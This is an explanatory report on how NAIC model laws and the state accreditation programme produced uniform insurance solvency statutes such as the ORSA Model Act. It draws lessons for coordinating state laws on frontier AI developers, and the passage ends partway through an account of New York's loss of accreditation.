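# NAIC accreditation and the uniform adoption of model laws by US states: the ORSA case and its lessons for frontier AI laws

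## Why insurance is regulated by fifty states, and what a model law is

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is a private association of the officials who head the insurance departments of the US states, the District of Columbia and the territories. It has no power to make law, but it drafts statutes, called model laws, and offers them to state legislatures. Since 1990 it has also run an accreditation programme, which certifies that a state's insurance department meets common standards for supervising insurers' solvency. Some of those standards require the state to have certain statutes in force. Legislatures across the country have passed solvency laws that follow NAIC models almost clause for clause. One of these models is the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Model Act of 2012, under which larger insurers must assess their own risks every year and file a confidential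 summary.

Whether accreditation produced that uniformity has some practical importance in 2026, because states have begun to pass laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, and those laws fall on the same handful of companies. An arrangement that keeps the laws of fifty states roughly similar without an act of Congress would be useful for AI if it could be copied. Insurance is unusual because the business plainly crosses state lines, yet the federal government mostly leaves its regulation to the states.

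### How the states came to supervise insurance

New Hampshire created the first post of insurance commissioner in 1850, and by 1871 nearly every state had some law specifically on insurance, according to the reference article *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2017). The Supreme Court's decision in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) kept insurance regulation with the states for seventy-five years. The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over commerce among the states, but the Court held that a Virginia statute on out-of-state insurers did not trespass on that power, because an insurance policy is a contract of indemnity, not an article of commerce. In the Court's view, a policy took effect where the agent delivered it, so it was a local transaction under local law.

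In the 1940s a group of insurers tried to use this doctrine to escape prosecution under a federal law. Federal prosecutors had indicted the South-Eastern Underwriters Association, whose nearly 200 member companies controlled 90 per cent of the fire insurance that stock companies sold in six southern states. The indictment alleged that the members had violated the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, by fixing premium rates and agents' commissions and organising boycotts against companies and customers who refused to cooperate. The insurers did not dispute that the Act forbids such conduct in other trades, but argued that fire insurance is not commerce. The trial court agreed. Thirty-five states filed briefs on the insurers' side.

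The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944). Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, granted that a policy on its own may be a local contract, but held that it is part of a series of dealings across state lines. Between 1931 and 1941, local agents in the six states collected $488 million in premiums and sent most of it to home offices elsewhere, and those offices sent back $215 million to pay losses. Only 18 of the companies had a home office in any of the six states; 127 had theirs in New York, Pennsylvania or Connecticut. Black explained that none of the older precedents had decided what Congress could do. They all concerned state statutes, and because Congress had passed nothing on the subject at the time, striking those statutes down would have left insurers with practically no legal restraint.

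The ruling put the states' authority in doubt. According to Hennosy's *NAIC produces Model Bulletin for Artificial Intelligence*, insurers began to announce that they would not file financial information with the states or pay state premium taxes. Hennosy, a former public affairs manager at the NAIC and now a severe critic of it, thinks state officials cared more about the tax revenue than about the regulatory power. The NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2024) gives a more flattering account, in which the association proposed the bill to remove uncertainty over who was in charge. Congress acted quickly, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act became law on 9 March 1945.

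The McCarran-Ferguson Act now forms a chapter of the United States Code, *Regulation of Insurance* (2023). In it Congress declared that continued state regulation and taxation of insurance is in the public interest, and that congressional silence does not bar either. Ordinarily a valid federal statute displaces a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Under the Act, a federal statute does not displace a state insurance law "unless such Act specifically relates to the business of insurance". Since the middle of 1948 the federal antitrust statutes have applied to insurance only to the extent that the states do not regulate it, although boycotts and coercion have remained federal offences throughout. The U.S. Supreme Court read the Act broadly in 1946, when it upheld a South Carolina tax of three per cent of premiums that applied only to out-of-state insurers.

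Congress gave the states authority over insurance in 1945, and it can take that authority back by naming insurance in a statute, as it did in January 2021 when it ended the antitrust exemption for health and dental insurers over the NAIC's objection. Federal antitrust laws also apply where a state stops regulating insurance. The NAIC describes the delegation as contingent. Hennosy calls it a loan, and adds that President Roosevelt, on signing the bill, expected jurisdiction to return to Congress within a few years. State regulators who want to keep their authority therefore have a lasting reason to worry about how their fifty systems are seen in Washington. Soon after 1945 they were already drafting common laws on insurance rates through the NAIC, partly to limit federal intervention.

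### The NAIC and its model laws

The NAIC dates from 1871 and is a non-profit corporation organised in Delaware. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 56 members: the chief insurance regulators of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and five territories (Puerto Rico, Guam, American Samoa, the US Virgin Islands and the Northern Mariana Islands). Under its bylaws (NAIC, 1999, amended several times since), each member has one vote, so Wyoming's commissioner counts for as much as California's. The full membership votes as one body, called the Plenary, in which state legislators have no vote.

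A model law is a statute that an association drafts for state legislatures to enact. At the NAIC, a proposal must pass a two-part test before drafting begins (NAIC 2023). The subject must call for a national minimum standard or for uniformity among the states, and the association must commit substantial staff and regulator time to promoting the result. A subject that fails the test can still become a guideline, a statement of good practice that carries less weight. State regulators have roughly a year to write the text, with help from NAIC staff. They write it in public meetings where insurers and consumer groups can comment. The draft then needs a two-thirds vote in the responsible committee and another in the Executive Committee and Plenary.

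The NAIC's vote to adopt a model law does not change the law of any state. The NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012) leaves blanks for the amount of the daily fine for late filing, the name of the state's open-records law, and the section number of the state's own definition of an insurer. A legislature may fill in the blanks and pass the text, amend it, or ignore it. In the Nevada Revised Statutes, *Exemption from risk management and ORSA requirements* matches the model's clause on which insurers are exempt nearly word for word. The NAIC supplied the wording, but the clause binds insurers in Nevada because the state's legislature enacted it.

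Hennosy suggests that, outside a few rules on Medicare supplement insurance, "pretend" would describe the NAIC's products better than "model". The remark is polemical, but it is legally correct, and for a long time it was nearly right about the practical effect too. PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC considers what a vote really means* (2008) reports that the association once approved models by a simple majority of members, but raised the threshold to two-thirds after finding that legislatures often failed to adopt them. The commissioners then discovered that they disagreed about what a yes vote committed them to. Under the NAIC's current rule, a commissioner who votes yes undertakes to devote resources to getting the model implemented in their own state, with the aim that a majority of states adopt it within three years. But commissioners can only lobby their legislatures, and the association's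 endorsement alone had a poor record of producing uniform statutes, so something more is needed to explain why later models spread so widely.

### One supervisor, thirty states

A hypothetical life insurer with its legal home in Iowa that sells policies there and in twenty-nine other states is a multi-state insurer. Iowa is its domiciliary state, the state whose insurance department leads its financial supervision. Real insurers often operate in more states. In the early 1940s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, the five largest life insurers all had home offices in or near New York City, and three were licensed in every state and the other two in every state except Texas.

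A policyholder of the Iowa company who lives in Ohio has a claim on the same pool of assets as a policyholder in Des Moines. If the company sets its premiums too low or buys bad bonds, and the Iowa department fails to notice, people in all thirty states bear the loss. The Ohio department can control which policies the company sells in Ohio. But what matters most to the Ohio policyholder is whether the company will have money to pay the claim in twenty years, and for that the Ohio department, like those in the other states, relies on Iowa officials whom it did not hire and cannot dismiss.

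The other twenty-nine states could each send their own examiners, but then thirty teams would go through the same books. They could trust Iowa instead, but they would need a reason to, since a department with weak legal powers or too few trained staff looks much like a good one until an insurer fails. A common statute gives the Iowa commissioner the same powers as the others but doesn't ensure that Iowa uses them well. Accreditation is meant to check both a department's statutes and its practice, and the NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026) puts the savings from avoiding duplicate examinations at millions of dollars.

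### The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment

The ORSA was a response to the near-collapse in 2008 of American International Group (AIG), the parent of many US insurers, because of losses at AIG Financial Products, a London unit that was not an insurer. State regulators supervised each insurance company separately, a system not designed to catch this kind of failure. The NAIC (2023) concludes that they also needed to assess the finances of the whole group and the danger it posed to the insurers inside it. This account suits the regulators because it places the trouble outside the companies they supervised, and Hennosy complains that the NAIC sent a past president to assure Congress that AIG was "not an insurance company". The NAIC began reviewing its solvency rules in 2008, voted for the ORSA in November 2011, and adopted the Model Act on 12 September 2012. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *NAIC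 Adopts ORSA Model Act* (2012), reported that the NAIC also expected the Act to make US regulation equivalent to Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers.

An insurer must carry out an ORSA if it collects more than $500 million a year in premium or belongs to a group that collects more than $1 billion. A commissioner can also require one from a troubled insurer that falls below these thresholds. The insurer makes the assessment at least once a year, and again whenever its risks change significantly. It sends a summary report to the lead state, which coordinates supervision of the group, and its domiciliary state can also request the report. The NAIC's manual for the report (2022) calls for three sections: how the company manages risk, how large its main risks are in normal and stressed conditions, and whether the group has enough capital for its business plan over the next few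 years. Regulators prescribe no standard stress test, since the judgement is supposed to be the company's own. The chief risk officer or an equivalent executive must sign a statement that the company uses the process it describes and that the board has received a copy of the report. The report is confidential and exempt from public-records requests and subpoenas. The NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment* (2026) estimates that regulators receive about 300 reports a year, roughly 200 from groups and 100 from single insurers.

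### The same question for frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each state sets its own thresholds of computing power and revenue to decide which companies its law covers. Because the few such companies have users in every state, a single developer may have to comply with three state laws for the same models, and with more as other legislatures follow. Nobody is responsible for keeping these laws consistent. The NAIC's own work on AI concerns its use by insurers. The law firm Mitchell Williams (2026) describes a pilot in which about a dozen states are testing a tool for evaluating AI systems that insurers use. For frontier AI, there is no association of state supervisors with one vote per state, no common text for legislatures to copy, and no accreditation that a state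 would want to keep. Could someone build these for AI, and would states have a reason to take part?

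## How a state department is accredited and how a model law becomes a standard

Several large insurers became insolvent in the mid-to-late 1980s, and in May 1988 Congress opened an inquiry into the failures. That September the NAIC began designing an accreditation programme. It adopted a list of standards for solvency supervision in June 1989, and in June 1990 it added a procedure for certifying the departments that met them, as an incentive for states to comply. The NAIC says a congressional report on weaknesses in state regulation prompted the programme. According to PropertyCasualty360's *PCI Opposes Receivership Model* (2006), Michael Koziol, a lawyer for the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America (PCI), told the NAIC that accreditation had been a response to pressure for a federal solvency law, and that the industry had supported it reluctantly.

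Accreditation is voluntary, and a review begins only when a department asks for one. But by early 2006 New York had the only state department without accreditation, and in January 2026 the NAIC counted 53 of its 56 members as accredited: the fifty states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Only American Samoa, Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands were not accredited. A department that lost its accreditation could no longer count on other states to accept its examinations of insurers.

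### What the standards cover

The standards have four parts. Part A covers the laws and regulations a state must have in force. It contains 22 standards for ordinary life, health and property insurers and a separate 18 for risk retention groups, which are liability insurers owned by their policyholders.

Part A standard 1 requires that a department have the power to examine an insurer whenever it thinks necessary, with complete access to the books and the right to question officers under oath. Standard 7 limits a property and liability insurer's exposure to any single risk, after reinsurance, to 10 per cent of its capital and surplus. Standard 14 calls for a guaranty fund, which pays policyholders when their insurer fails. Standard 20, the ORSA standard, is a single sentence providing that state law should contain the ORSA Model Act "or a substantially similar law".

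The preamble to Part A lets a state comply through a statute, a regulation, an administrative practice under the commissioner's general powers, or a combination of these, if the result achieves the standard's objective. States have a real choice for some standards, but probably less of one for ORSA, because the Model Act makes insurers' reports confidential and a commissioner could hardly do that by changing office practice. The department usually has to ask its legislature for a statute.

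Part A applies only to the supervision of multi-state insurers. An insurer counts as multi-state if it holds a licence or does business outside its home state, or if it reinsures risks located in at least two states. A company that sells only in its home state falls outside the programme. Part A also excludes title insurers and, except for a capital requirement, most health organisations. A state can skip the standards on certain intermediaries, such as managing general agents, if it shows that none operate there.

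Part B covers how departments use their powers, and it applies to a wider range of insurers than Part A. A department should have enough qualified staff, look first at the companies most likely to be in trouble, bring bad findings promptly to the commissioner, and act on them or show why no action was necessary. The NAIC expects the lead state to review a group's ORSA report and share it with the other states concerned within 120 days of receiving it, and allows 180 days when the report covers a single insurer. A department can therefore fall short if it doesn't read the reports, even when the legislature has passed the ORSA Model Act in full.

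Part C covers training, minimum qualifications and the department's ability to keep its staff. Since 2021 departments have had to report if they pay certain solvency staff less than a set range. The review team does not consider Part C when it recommends whether to accredit a department, so low pay affects the recommendation only if it leaves the department short of the qualified people that Part B requires. Part D covers the licensing of new insurers, insurers' moves from one home state to another, and takeovers. A state could not lose its accreditation for poor work in these areas until January 2022, when the NAIC changed the rule.

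### How a review works

The department first completes a self-evaluation guide, citing its own state's provisions. The guide sets out the laws, procedures and personnel practices that the standards require. The NAIC's lawyers check the Part A answers, reading the statutes where necessary, and write a report that lists any exceptions. The department must respond formally to the exceptions.

The NAIC also assembles a review team, generally three to eight people, depending on how many multi-state insurers have their legal home in the state. The team should include at least one former senior regulator with no interest in the outcome, and the state may object to any member. The NAIC pays the reviewers by the hour and sends a staff observer to keep the reviews consistent. The visit lasts three to five days. The team reads examination reports and the working papers behind them, reviews the files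 on selected companies, interviews staff, and asks the commissioner about their role in solvency oversight. At the end, it discusses its findings with the department.

The team makes a recommendation, but the decision belongs to the Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Committee, known as the F Committee, whose members are state insurance commissioners. The committee considers the team's reports at the NAIC's national meetings, in sessions open only to regulators because the discussion may involve confidential information about insurers. Officials from the state under review attend, answer questions and leave. The committee may overrule the team, but it must state its reasons and base them on facts relevant to the standards.

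Accreditation lasts five years. About a year before the next full review, the department undergoes a lighter review to find weaknesses in its analysis and examination of insurers. The department also files an updated self-evaluation guide on each anniversary of its accreditation. NAIC staff summarise it, and the committee decides whether the state still complies. If the committee learns of a problem in between, it can order a special review.

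A state that no longer complies faces probation, suspension or revocation. A state cannot appeal against probation, which comes with a letter setting out conditions, but it keeps its accreditation, and the NAIC may announce the renewal as it would any other. A state can appeal against suspension or revocation to a hearing panel, and it remains fully accredited during the appeal. The NAIC should make no public announcement until the appeal period ends without an appeal or the panel upholds the decision.

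If the committee decides against a department that is not yet accredited, the department has 15 days to withdraw its request, appeal, or ask the committee to put the decision on hold while the state corrects the problem, by legislation if necessary. A commissioner who chooses to wait can give the legislature a specific list of missing provisions and explain that accreditation depends on them.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are. The committee's members judge their peers and will later face review themselves. The NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation (F) Committee* (2023) records that the committee voted on 21 March 2023 to renew the accreditation of Nebraska, Virginia and West Virginia; the commissioners of Nebraska and Virginia were both members of it. The NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation (F) Committee August 12, 2026, Minutes*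 (2026) records that it renewed Arkansas, the District of Columbia, Indiana and Michigan on 11 August 2026. The public minutes give only the names of the states. A run of renewals could mean that departments fix their faults before the vote, or that the programme rarely fails anybody.

### From model law to standard

A model law that the NAIC has adopted becomes a Part A standard only through a separate procedure, whose current form dates from March 1998. The group that worked on the model usually sends the F Committee a proposal, which must include five statements. The sponsors must explain how the standard relates directly to solvency surveillance and why adoption by every jurisdiction may be desirable. They must report how many jurisdictions already have the law or something like it, and how it has worked there. They must also identify the provisions a state would need to comply and, if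 reasonably quantifiable, estimate the cost to insurers and the effect on departments.

The timetable follows the NAIC's three national meetings a year. In a recent case, the NAIC added two requirements to its models on insurance holding companies in 2020. One is the group capital calculation, a yearly filing on the capital of a whole insurance group, including its non-insurance companies. The other is a liquidity stress test for insurers that meet certain criteria.

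| Step | Rule | The 2020 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC adopts the model or revision | Two-thirds vote | 9 December 2020 |
| F Committee proposes it as a standard | After public testimony at the summer meeting | 14 August 2021 |
| Executive Committee and Plenary vote to open it for comment | Fall meeting | Fall 2021 |
| Public comment ("exposure") | One year from 1 January | 2022 |
| F Committee votes on the standard | 60 per cent, at the summer meeting | August 2023 |
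| Executive Committee and Plenary vote | 60 per cent, at the fall meeting | Fall 2023 |
| Standard takes effect | Two years after the next 1 January | 1 January 2026 |

Five years passed between the vote on the model law and the deadline for states to adopt it. The last two years are mainly to give legislatures time to pass the bill. Even a legislature that meets every second year, like that of Texas, has a regular session in that period.

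The F Committee had 15 members in August 2026, according to the NAIC (2026), so nine votes meet the threshold there. If all 56 members of the Plenary vote, 34 can make a model law a condition of accreditation, fewer than the 38 needed to adopt the model as a recommendation to states. A new model must clear that higher threshold first, so the difference matters less, but up to 22 commissioners can still be bound by a standard they voted against.

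The year-long comment period on the holding company revisions drew two letters, one from the trade association of risk retention groups and one from the NAIC's own task force on them. Both asked that commissioners be free to exempt such groups from the capital filing where it would serve no purpose. Before opening the proposal for comment, the F Committee had already changed the text so that a commissioner could exempt a qualifying group without making it file even once. The committee that sponsored the revisions wanted an earlier date, 7 November 2022, for states that supervise groups with business in the European Union or the United Kingdom, because of a deadline in an agreement between the United States and the EU. The F Committee instead set one date for all states, though it "strongly encourages" those affected to act sooner. Mitchell Williams' *NAIC 2023 Fall Meeting Summary* records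 the final approval.

The committee can speed up a change by a three-fourths vote (12 of 15 members). It may then waive the normal steps and send the change straight to the Executive Committee and Plenary, where 60 per cent must again approve. The committee must explain the need for speed in its report and summarise the interested parties' positions objectively. It used an expedited process in 2019 for revisions to the reinsurance models, which the same agreement with the EU had made urgent. Changes to Parts B, C and D, and to the NAIC manuals that the standards incorporate, need no waiting period.

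The committee can also remove standards. In March 2023 it unanimously removed a model regulation on actuarial opinions from Part A, after a task force found that the regulation duplicated a newer NAIC manual. States did not have to repeal their versions.

### How similar is similar enough

Most of the major standards, including the one on ORSA, require a law "substantially similar" to the model. Reviewers test this with a list of what the NAIC calls significant elements. Each is a question that cites a section of the model, and the state's provision must be "similar to" that section. For the group capital calculation, one question is whether the person who ultimately controls the insurer must file the calculation every year. Another is whether the law exempts a group that has only one insurer, provided that insurer writes business only in its home state and takes on none from other insurers.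 The legislature may otherwise arrange and word its statute as it likes, and it can leave out parts of the model that are not on the list. If a department is unsure whether a law is close enough, the F Committee gives an advisory opinion.

Accreditation therefore requires less uniformity than many states deliver. Nevada's clause on exemptions from ORSA, for example, follows the model almost word for word. States probably copy the model because it saves the legislature the drafting and the insurance department never has to argue that the state's law is similar enough. Accreditation gives states a reason to legislate on the subject, but the ready-made text probably explains much of the sameness in wording.

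Other standards, including the one for guaranty funds, require only a "regulatory framework" such as that in the NAIC's models. In December 2023, the NAIC amended its model for property and casualty guaranty funds to protect policyholders whose insurer transfers their policies to another company or splits itself up, and to clarify the coverage of cyber insurance. Dana Popish Severinghaus, who chaired the NAIC's task force on receivership and insolvency, concluded in a memorandum to the F Committee, *2023 Amendments to the Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Association Model Act* (2024), that states could comply without adopting the amendments, because the standard requires a framework and not specific elements of the model. The year of exposure was also unnecessary. The committee asked for comments for 30 days, received none, and accepted the recommendation, according to the NAIC's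 *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation (F) Committee Aug. 13, 2024, Minutes* (2024).

The choice between the two tests strongly affects how uniform state laws become. It was also the central issue in the hardest-fought dispute on record over a proposed standard.

### The receivership dispute of 2007

When an insurer fails, a state court usually puts it into receivership. The insurance commissioner takes it over and either rehabilitates it or sells its assets and pays its creditors in a set order. The NAIC published a model receivership act in the 1990s, but many states did not adopt it. In December 2005 it approved a longer replacement, the Insurer Receivership Model Act (IRMA). Mondaq's *NAIC Adopts New Receivership Model Act* reported that the NAIC, to put pressure on the states, had already begun to work out which parts of IRMA to require for accreditation. By September 2006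 a working group had a list of about 20 "critical elements", with references to some 40 sections of the act, according to NOLHGA's *NAIC Solicits Comments on Proposed IRMA-based State Accreditation Standards* (2006). NOLHGA, the national organisation of the guaranty associations that protect holders of life and health policies, had a direct interest in how receiverships are run.

It opposed the plan, and so did many others. PCI told the NAIC that it could not recommend "a single element" of IRMA. Koziol called accreditation a "back door" form of legislation, acceptable only for solvency rules, and argued that IRMA applied to insurers that could no longer be kept solvent. State legislators made the same point in July 2006 through the National Conference of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL). NCOIL's *Resolution Regarding Efforts to Make Insurer Receivership Model Act (“IRMA”) Provisions Part* (2006)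 added that IRMA's benefits were unclear, that consumers might bear much of its cost, and that the NAIC should stop trying to shorten the process for adopting standards. The following spring, the guaranty associations warned against requiring a new and untested law, particularly one so controversial. NOLHGA's *NAIC To Hold June Hearing on Proposed Changes to Financial Accreditation Standards* (2007) lists the life insurers' trade association among those with similar concerns.

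The F Committee heard the arguments in San Francisco in June 2007. Douglas Hartz, a former Nebraska regulator who had helped develop IRMA, replied that it did bear on solvency because it provided ways to detect trouble early and perhaps avoid a receivership. Brian Kennedy, a Rhode Island legislator and vice president of NCOIL, complained that a process that had once taken five years was now moving too fast. PropertyCasualty360 reports that he suggested that no model become a standard until at least 26 states had adopted it. Some states also had doubts, according to Insurance Journal, but a majority of the committee voted to open IRMA for a year of comment. PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Puts Model Audit Rule Up for Comment* (2007) reported that the full membership agreed that autumn, and that IRMA was to replace the older model that the standards then cited.

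The argument that receivership has nothing to do with solvency was weaker than its supporters made it sound, because the standards already referred to a receivership model and PCI itself accepted that accreditation should require a state to have a receivership law. PCI objected to a list of specific provisions, and the opponents largely got their way on that point. Part A standard 13 now names IRMA, but it calls for a "receivership scheme" run by the commissioner and omits the words "substantially similar". Regulators read the standard loosely. In the NAIC's *Receivership and Insolvency (E) Task Force March 12, 2021, Minutes* (2021), the chair's representative noted that many states still defined a reciprocal state, one whose receivership orders they will recognise, in terms taken from an earlier model. At the same meeting, the task force dropped the idea of writing guidance to clarify the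 standard, for fear that states might misread it. In July 2024, more than eighteen years after the NAIC adopted IRMA, Hilton's *Regulators discuss the benefits of updated IRMA language for receivership* (2024) described a Pennsylvania official still explaining the model's advantages to other regulators.

A revised model regulation on insurers' annual audits, based on the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, came before the committee on the same day in 2007 and fared differently. PCI had initially opposed this model too, but by June 2007 it supported making it a standard. The regulation applied to every insurer licensed in a state, not only to those with their legal home there, so PCI expected differing state versions to cost its members more than a single rule would. The association of mutual insurers remained opposed. The regulation is now Part A standard 11, under the stricter "substantially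 similar" test.

Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a detailed standard has a better chance when much of the industry prefers one law to fifty. This makes the effect of accreditation harder to measure. If the F Committee tends to require models that regulators and insurers already accept, some states would have passed those laws anyway, and a high adoption rate among required models overstates the effect of the requirement. Kennedy's rule of 26 states would have made the problem worse, because accreditation could then have brought in only the remaining states.

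### What the committee leaves out

The committee still makes only some revisions compulsory. The NAIC's *New or Revised Financial Solvency Regulation-Related Model Laws and Regulations* (2026) gives the status of three sets of revisions as of August 2026. Only the 2020 revisions, which cover the group capital calculation and the liquidity stress test, are compulsory. The 2023 guaranty fund amendments are "acceptable" but not required, and so are the 2021 revisions to the holding company models, which are meant to keep an insurer's affiliates providing essential services after it goes into receivership. A state's holding company act can therefore meet the accreditation standard without including the latest revisions. As before, the optional provisions matter mainly after an insurer has failed.

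The committee has also found it hard to agree on which companies the programme should cover. Its charges for 2026 included overseeing an Accreditation Scope and Alignment Working Group. According to the NAIC's *Accreditation Scope and Alignment (H) Working Group*, the group was to decide whether the programme's scope still fitted its objectives or missed any multi-state companies or activities, and to compare how states regulate the companies already covered. It met five times in closed session between February and August 2026 and finished the comparison, which the NAIC plans to publish.

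On 12 August 2026 Larry Deiter, South Dakota's insurance director and the F Committee's vice chair, told the committee that the group's discussions of scope had stalled and that a consensus was unlikely. He added that the NAIC had set up the group as a general review, not in response to any known problem. The committee voted unanimously to disband the group. Some companies at the edges of the programme do cause confusion, including captive insurers, which mostly insure their own parent companies, and others with restricted licences. The NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation (F) Committee March 23, 2026, Minutes* (2026) show that the committee took a more modest approach to these companies. It asked other NAIC groups to consider guidance for licensing staff and a new category on a reporting form, so that regulators in other states can at least see what kind of company they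 are dealing with.

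## What a state gains from accreditation and what it loses without it

Seeking accreditation takes a state time and effort, and the NAIC cannot punish a state that declines. For this reason, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, concluded in *Insurance Regulation* (1991) that the NAIC could not run an effective national system. GAO thought the NAIC would remain weak even if every state passed a law giving it some of its authority.

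In a brief for state legislators, the NAIC (2018) gave three reasons for a state to want accreditation. Shared examinations save insurers money, a state that loses accreditation may lose insurers and damage its department's reputation, and consistent state laws help to keep the federal government from taking over insurance regulation. These pressures affect different people. Insurers pay for extra examinations, commissioners and their staff care about reputation, and a federal takeover would remove every state's authority at once.

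### Fewer examinations

A state examines the insurers it licenses, including those based elsewhere. In Maryland, under *Md. Code Regs. 31.04.01.02*, the commissioner must examine an out-of-state insurer at least once every five years, but may accept a report from the insurer's home state instead. Since 1 January 1994, the commissioner has been able to accept that report only if the home state's department is accredited, with some exceptions.

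This is inter-state reliance, and the rule comes from the NAIC's Model Law on Examinations, which became an accreditation standard in 1991. Randall's *Insurance Regulation in the United States* (1999) explains that a state could not be accredited without enacting the rule or something close to it, and that an accredited state that ignored the rule could presumably lose its own accreditation. The NAIC thus got its members to apply, under their own laws, a sanction that it could not impose itself. The sanction falls on the unaccredited state's insurers rather than on the state itself. Fogel's *Insurance Regulation* (1992), GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, explains that the NAIC expected those insurers to lobby their home states to become accredited.

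The hypothetical Iowa insurer with licences in thirty states shows how much might be at stake. Suppose an examination costs the insurer $200,000, every state wants one every five years, and the other twenty-nine states are all accredited.

| Iowa's status and the other states' response | Examinations in five years | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited; all 29 accept Iowa's report | 1 | $200,000 |
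| Unaccredited; each of the 29 makes its own examination | 30 | $6,000,000 |
| Unaccredited; one accredited state repeats the examination and the other 28 accept the result | 2 | $400,000 |
| Unaccredited; an examiner from an accredited state takes part in Iowa's examination | 1 | $200,000 plus the examiner's time |

Iowa's absence from the programme costs this insurer somewhere between almost nothing and an extra $5.8 million every five years, or $1.16 million a year. The maximum depends on how many other states have joined. If only nine of the twenty-nine were accredited and the rest still accepted Iowa's report, the extra cost would be at most $1.8 million over five years. The penalty was therefore smallest when the programme was new, and it could be largest for the last state left outside.

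The model law itself gave unaccredited states their easiest way to avoid the sanction. An accredited state may accept an unaccredited state's examination report if one of the examiners works for an accredited department, reviews the working papers, and swears that the examination met that department's standards. Neighbouring states already examined large insurers jointly, so an examiner from an accredited state would usually be present. A former Vermont commissioner called the sanction "window-dressing", and a lawyer for an insurers' trade association called borrowing examiners a loophole. Some unaccredited states also scheduled examinations just before the 1994 deadline, which put off any penalty for another year.

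Nevertheless, when only nineteen states were accredited, the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report* warned that accredited states might re-examine companies from unaccredited ones or refuse to let those companies sell insurance. The NAIC accredited Washington's department in December 1993, weeks before the rule took effect. The warning may not have decided the matter, but it gave legislators a reason to act that was unrelated to the merits of any particular model law.

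### Where insurers have their legal home

An insurer facing repeated examinations could also move its legal home to an accredited state. Randall expected legislatures to worry that tax revenue and jobs might leave with it. The NAIC still lists the loss of insurers among the consequences of losing accreditation.

This threat depends on the examination rule. An insurer that can solve its problem by inviting one examiner from a neighbouring state has little reason to move. If an insurer did move its legal home, the state would probably keep much of its tax revenue, since states tax the premiums that out-of-state insurers collect from their residents. The insurer's offices and staff could also stay, but the state would lose its leading role in supervising the company. Randall describes both the repeated examinations and the moves as theoretical, although a large employer may get a legislator's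 attention just by raising the possibility.

### Reputation

Fogel told the subcommittee in *Insurance Regulation* (1993) that before the examination rule took effect, an unaccredited state faced no penalty "other than peer pressure". Even so, by April 1992, 42 states had passed packages of laws designed to meet at least some of the standards, according to the NAIC. Some were no doubt preparing for 1994, but Florida used emergency procedures to adopt the required regulations only weeks before its review, and gained accreditation in December 1990. It faced no re-examination penalty at the time, so reputation or concern about Congress is a better explanation.

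The NAIC itself thought reputation mattered to states. In January 1993 it asked GAO not to name the states whose review papers its auditors were reading. A hearing the previous year had made some names public. The NAIC warned that disclosure would embarrass states and could discourage them from taking part. GAO refused to promise confidentiality and replied that the programme's success depended on its credibility.

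Departments still use accreditation to show their competence. When Oregon renewed its accreditation in 2025, Insurance Journal quoted acting commissioner TK Keen calling it a testament to the staff's professionalism and expertise. But most of this benefit goes to the commissioner and staff, not to the legislators who have to pass the bills accreditation requires.

### The threat from Congress

One motive for accreditation was to avoid federal regulation. The NAIC's 2018 brief describes accreditation as "a key defense against federal intrusion" that might result from inconsistent state laws. In December 1991, Ohio's commissioner, Harold Duryee, told the NAIC that strong state departments were the only way of "staving off the federal regulation". John Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, introduced bills in 1992 and 1993 to make solvency regulation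 partly federal. The 1993 bill would have created a five-member commission to set national standards that overrode state law and to supervise insurers that obtained a federal certificate. States would have kept control of rates, policy wording and sales practices.

This fear gives the states a common interest but gives any single state only a weak reason to act. If Congress stays out, every state keeps its authority, including those that did nothing to help, and one small state's decision to join would hardly change what Congress does. The examination rule partly solves this problem because not joining hurts the state, or at least its insurers.

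The threat receded after the Republicans won Congress in November 1994 and Dingell lost the chair. In 1995 the NAIC extended the deadline for eight standards and made new ones harder to add. In 1996 it let states meet standards through regulations or established practice, and in 1997 it dropped two model laws from the list. It never adopted accreditation standards on market conduct, meaning how insurers sell policies and handle claims, although in 1991 its subcommittee had unanimously supported publishing a draft that called for fourteen model acts or comparable provisions. Inter-state reliance may help to explain why the NAIC treated market conduct differently, since a state can police sales to its own residents without another state's help.

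In Randall's account, states cede some power to the NAIC when Congress threatens them and reclaim it when the threat passes. The timing fits this account, but pressure from insurers and state politicians also contributed. State Farm had refused to pay increases in the NAIC's database fees since 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *Pressure Mounts to Curb Insurance Industry Guard* reported that by 1996 an insurers' trade association had nearly invited its members to withhold these fees, which supplied about 45 per cent of the NAIC's revenue. It also reported that a new group of conservative commissioners was attacking accreditation from within the NAIC.

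States also kept joining after the threat from Congress had passed. The NAIC had accredited 19 by the end of 1992 and 32 a year later. By August 2001, according to GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (2001), 47 states and the District of Columbia were accredited. Fear of Congress therefore explains why the NAIC created the programme better than it explains why the programme lasted. Looser standards in the mid-1990s also made joining easier, and Randall reports that several departments gained accreditation as a result.

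### New York outside, 1993 to 2009

New York and Florida were the first two states to gain accreditation, in December 1990. The NAIC's accreditation committee suspended New York's accreditation on 6 March 1993, the programme's first suspension. PropertyCasualty360 (2009) reported that New York's insurance department had gone nineteen years without accreditation, but the gap was sixteen and a half years by GAO's dates.

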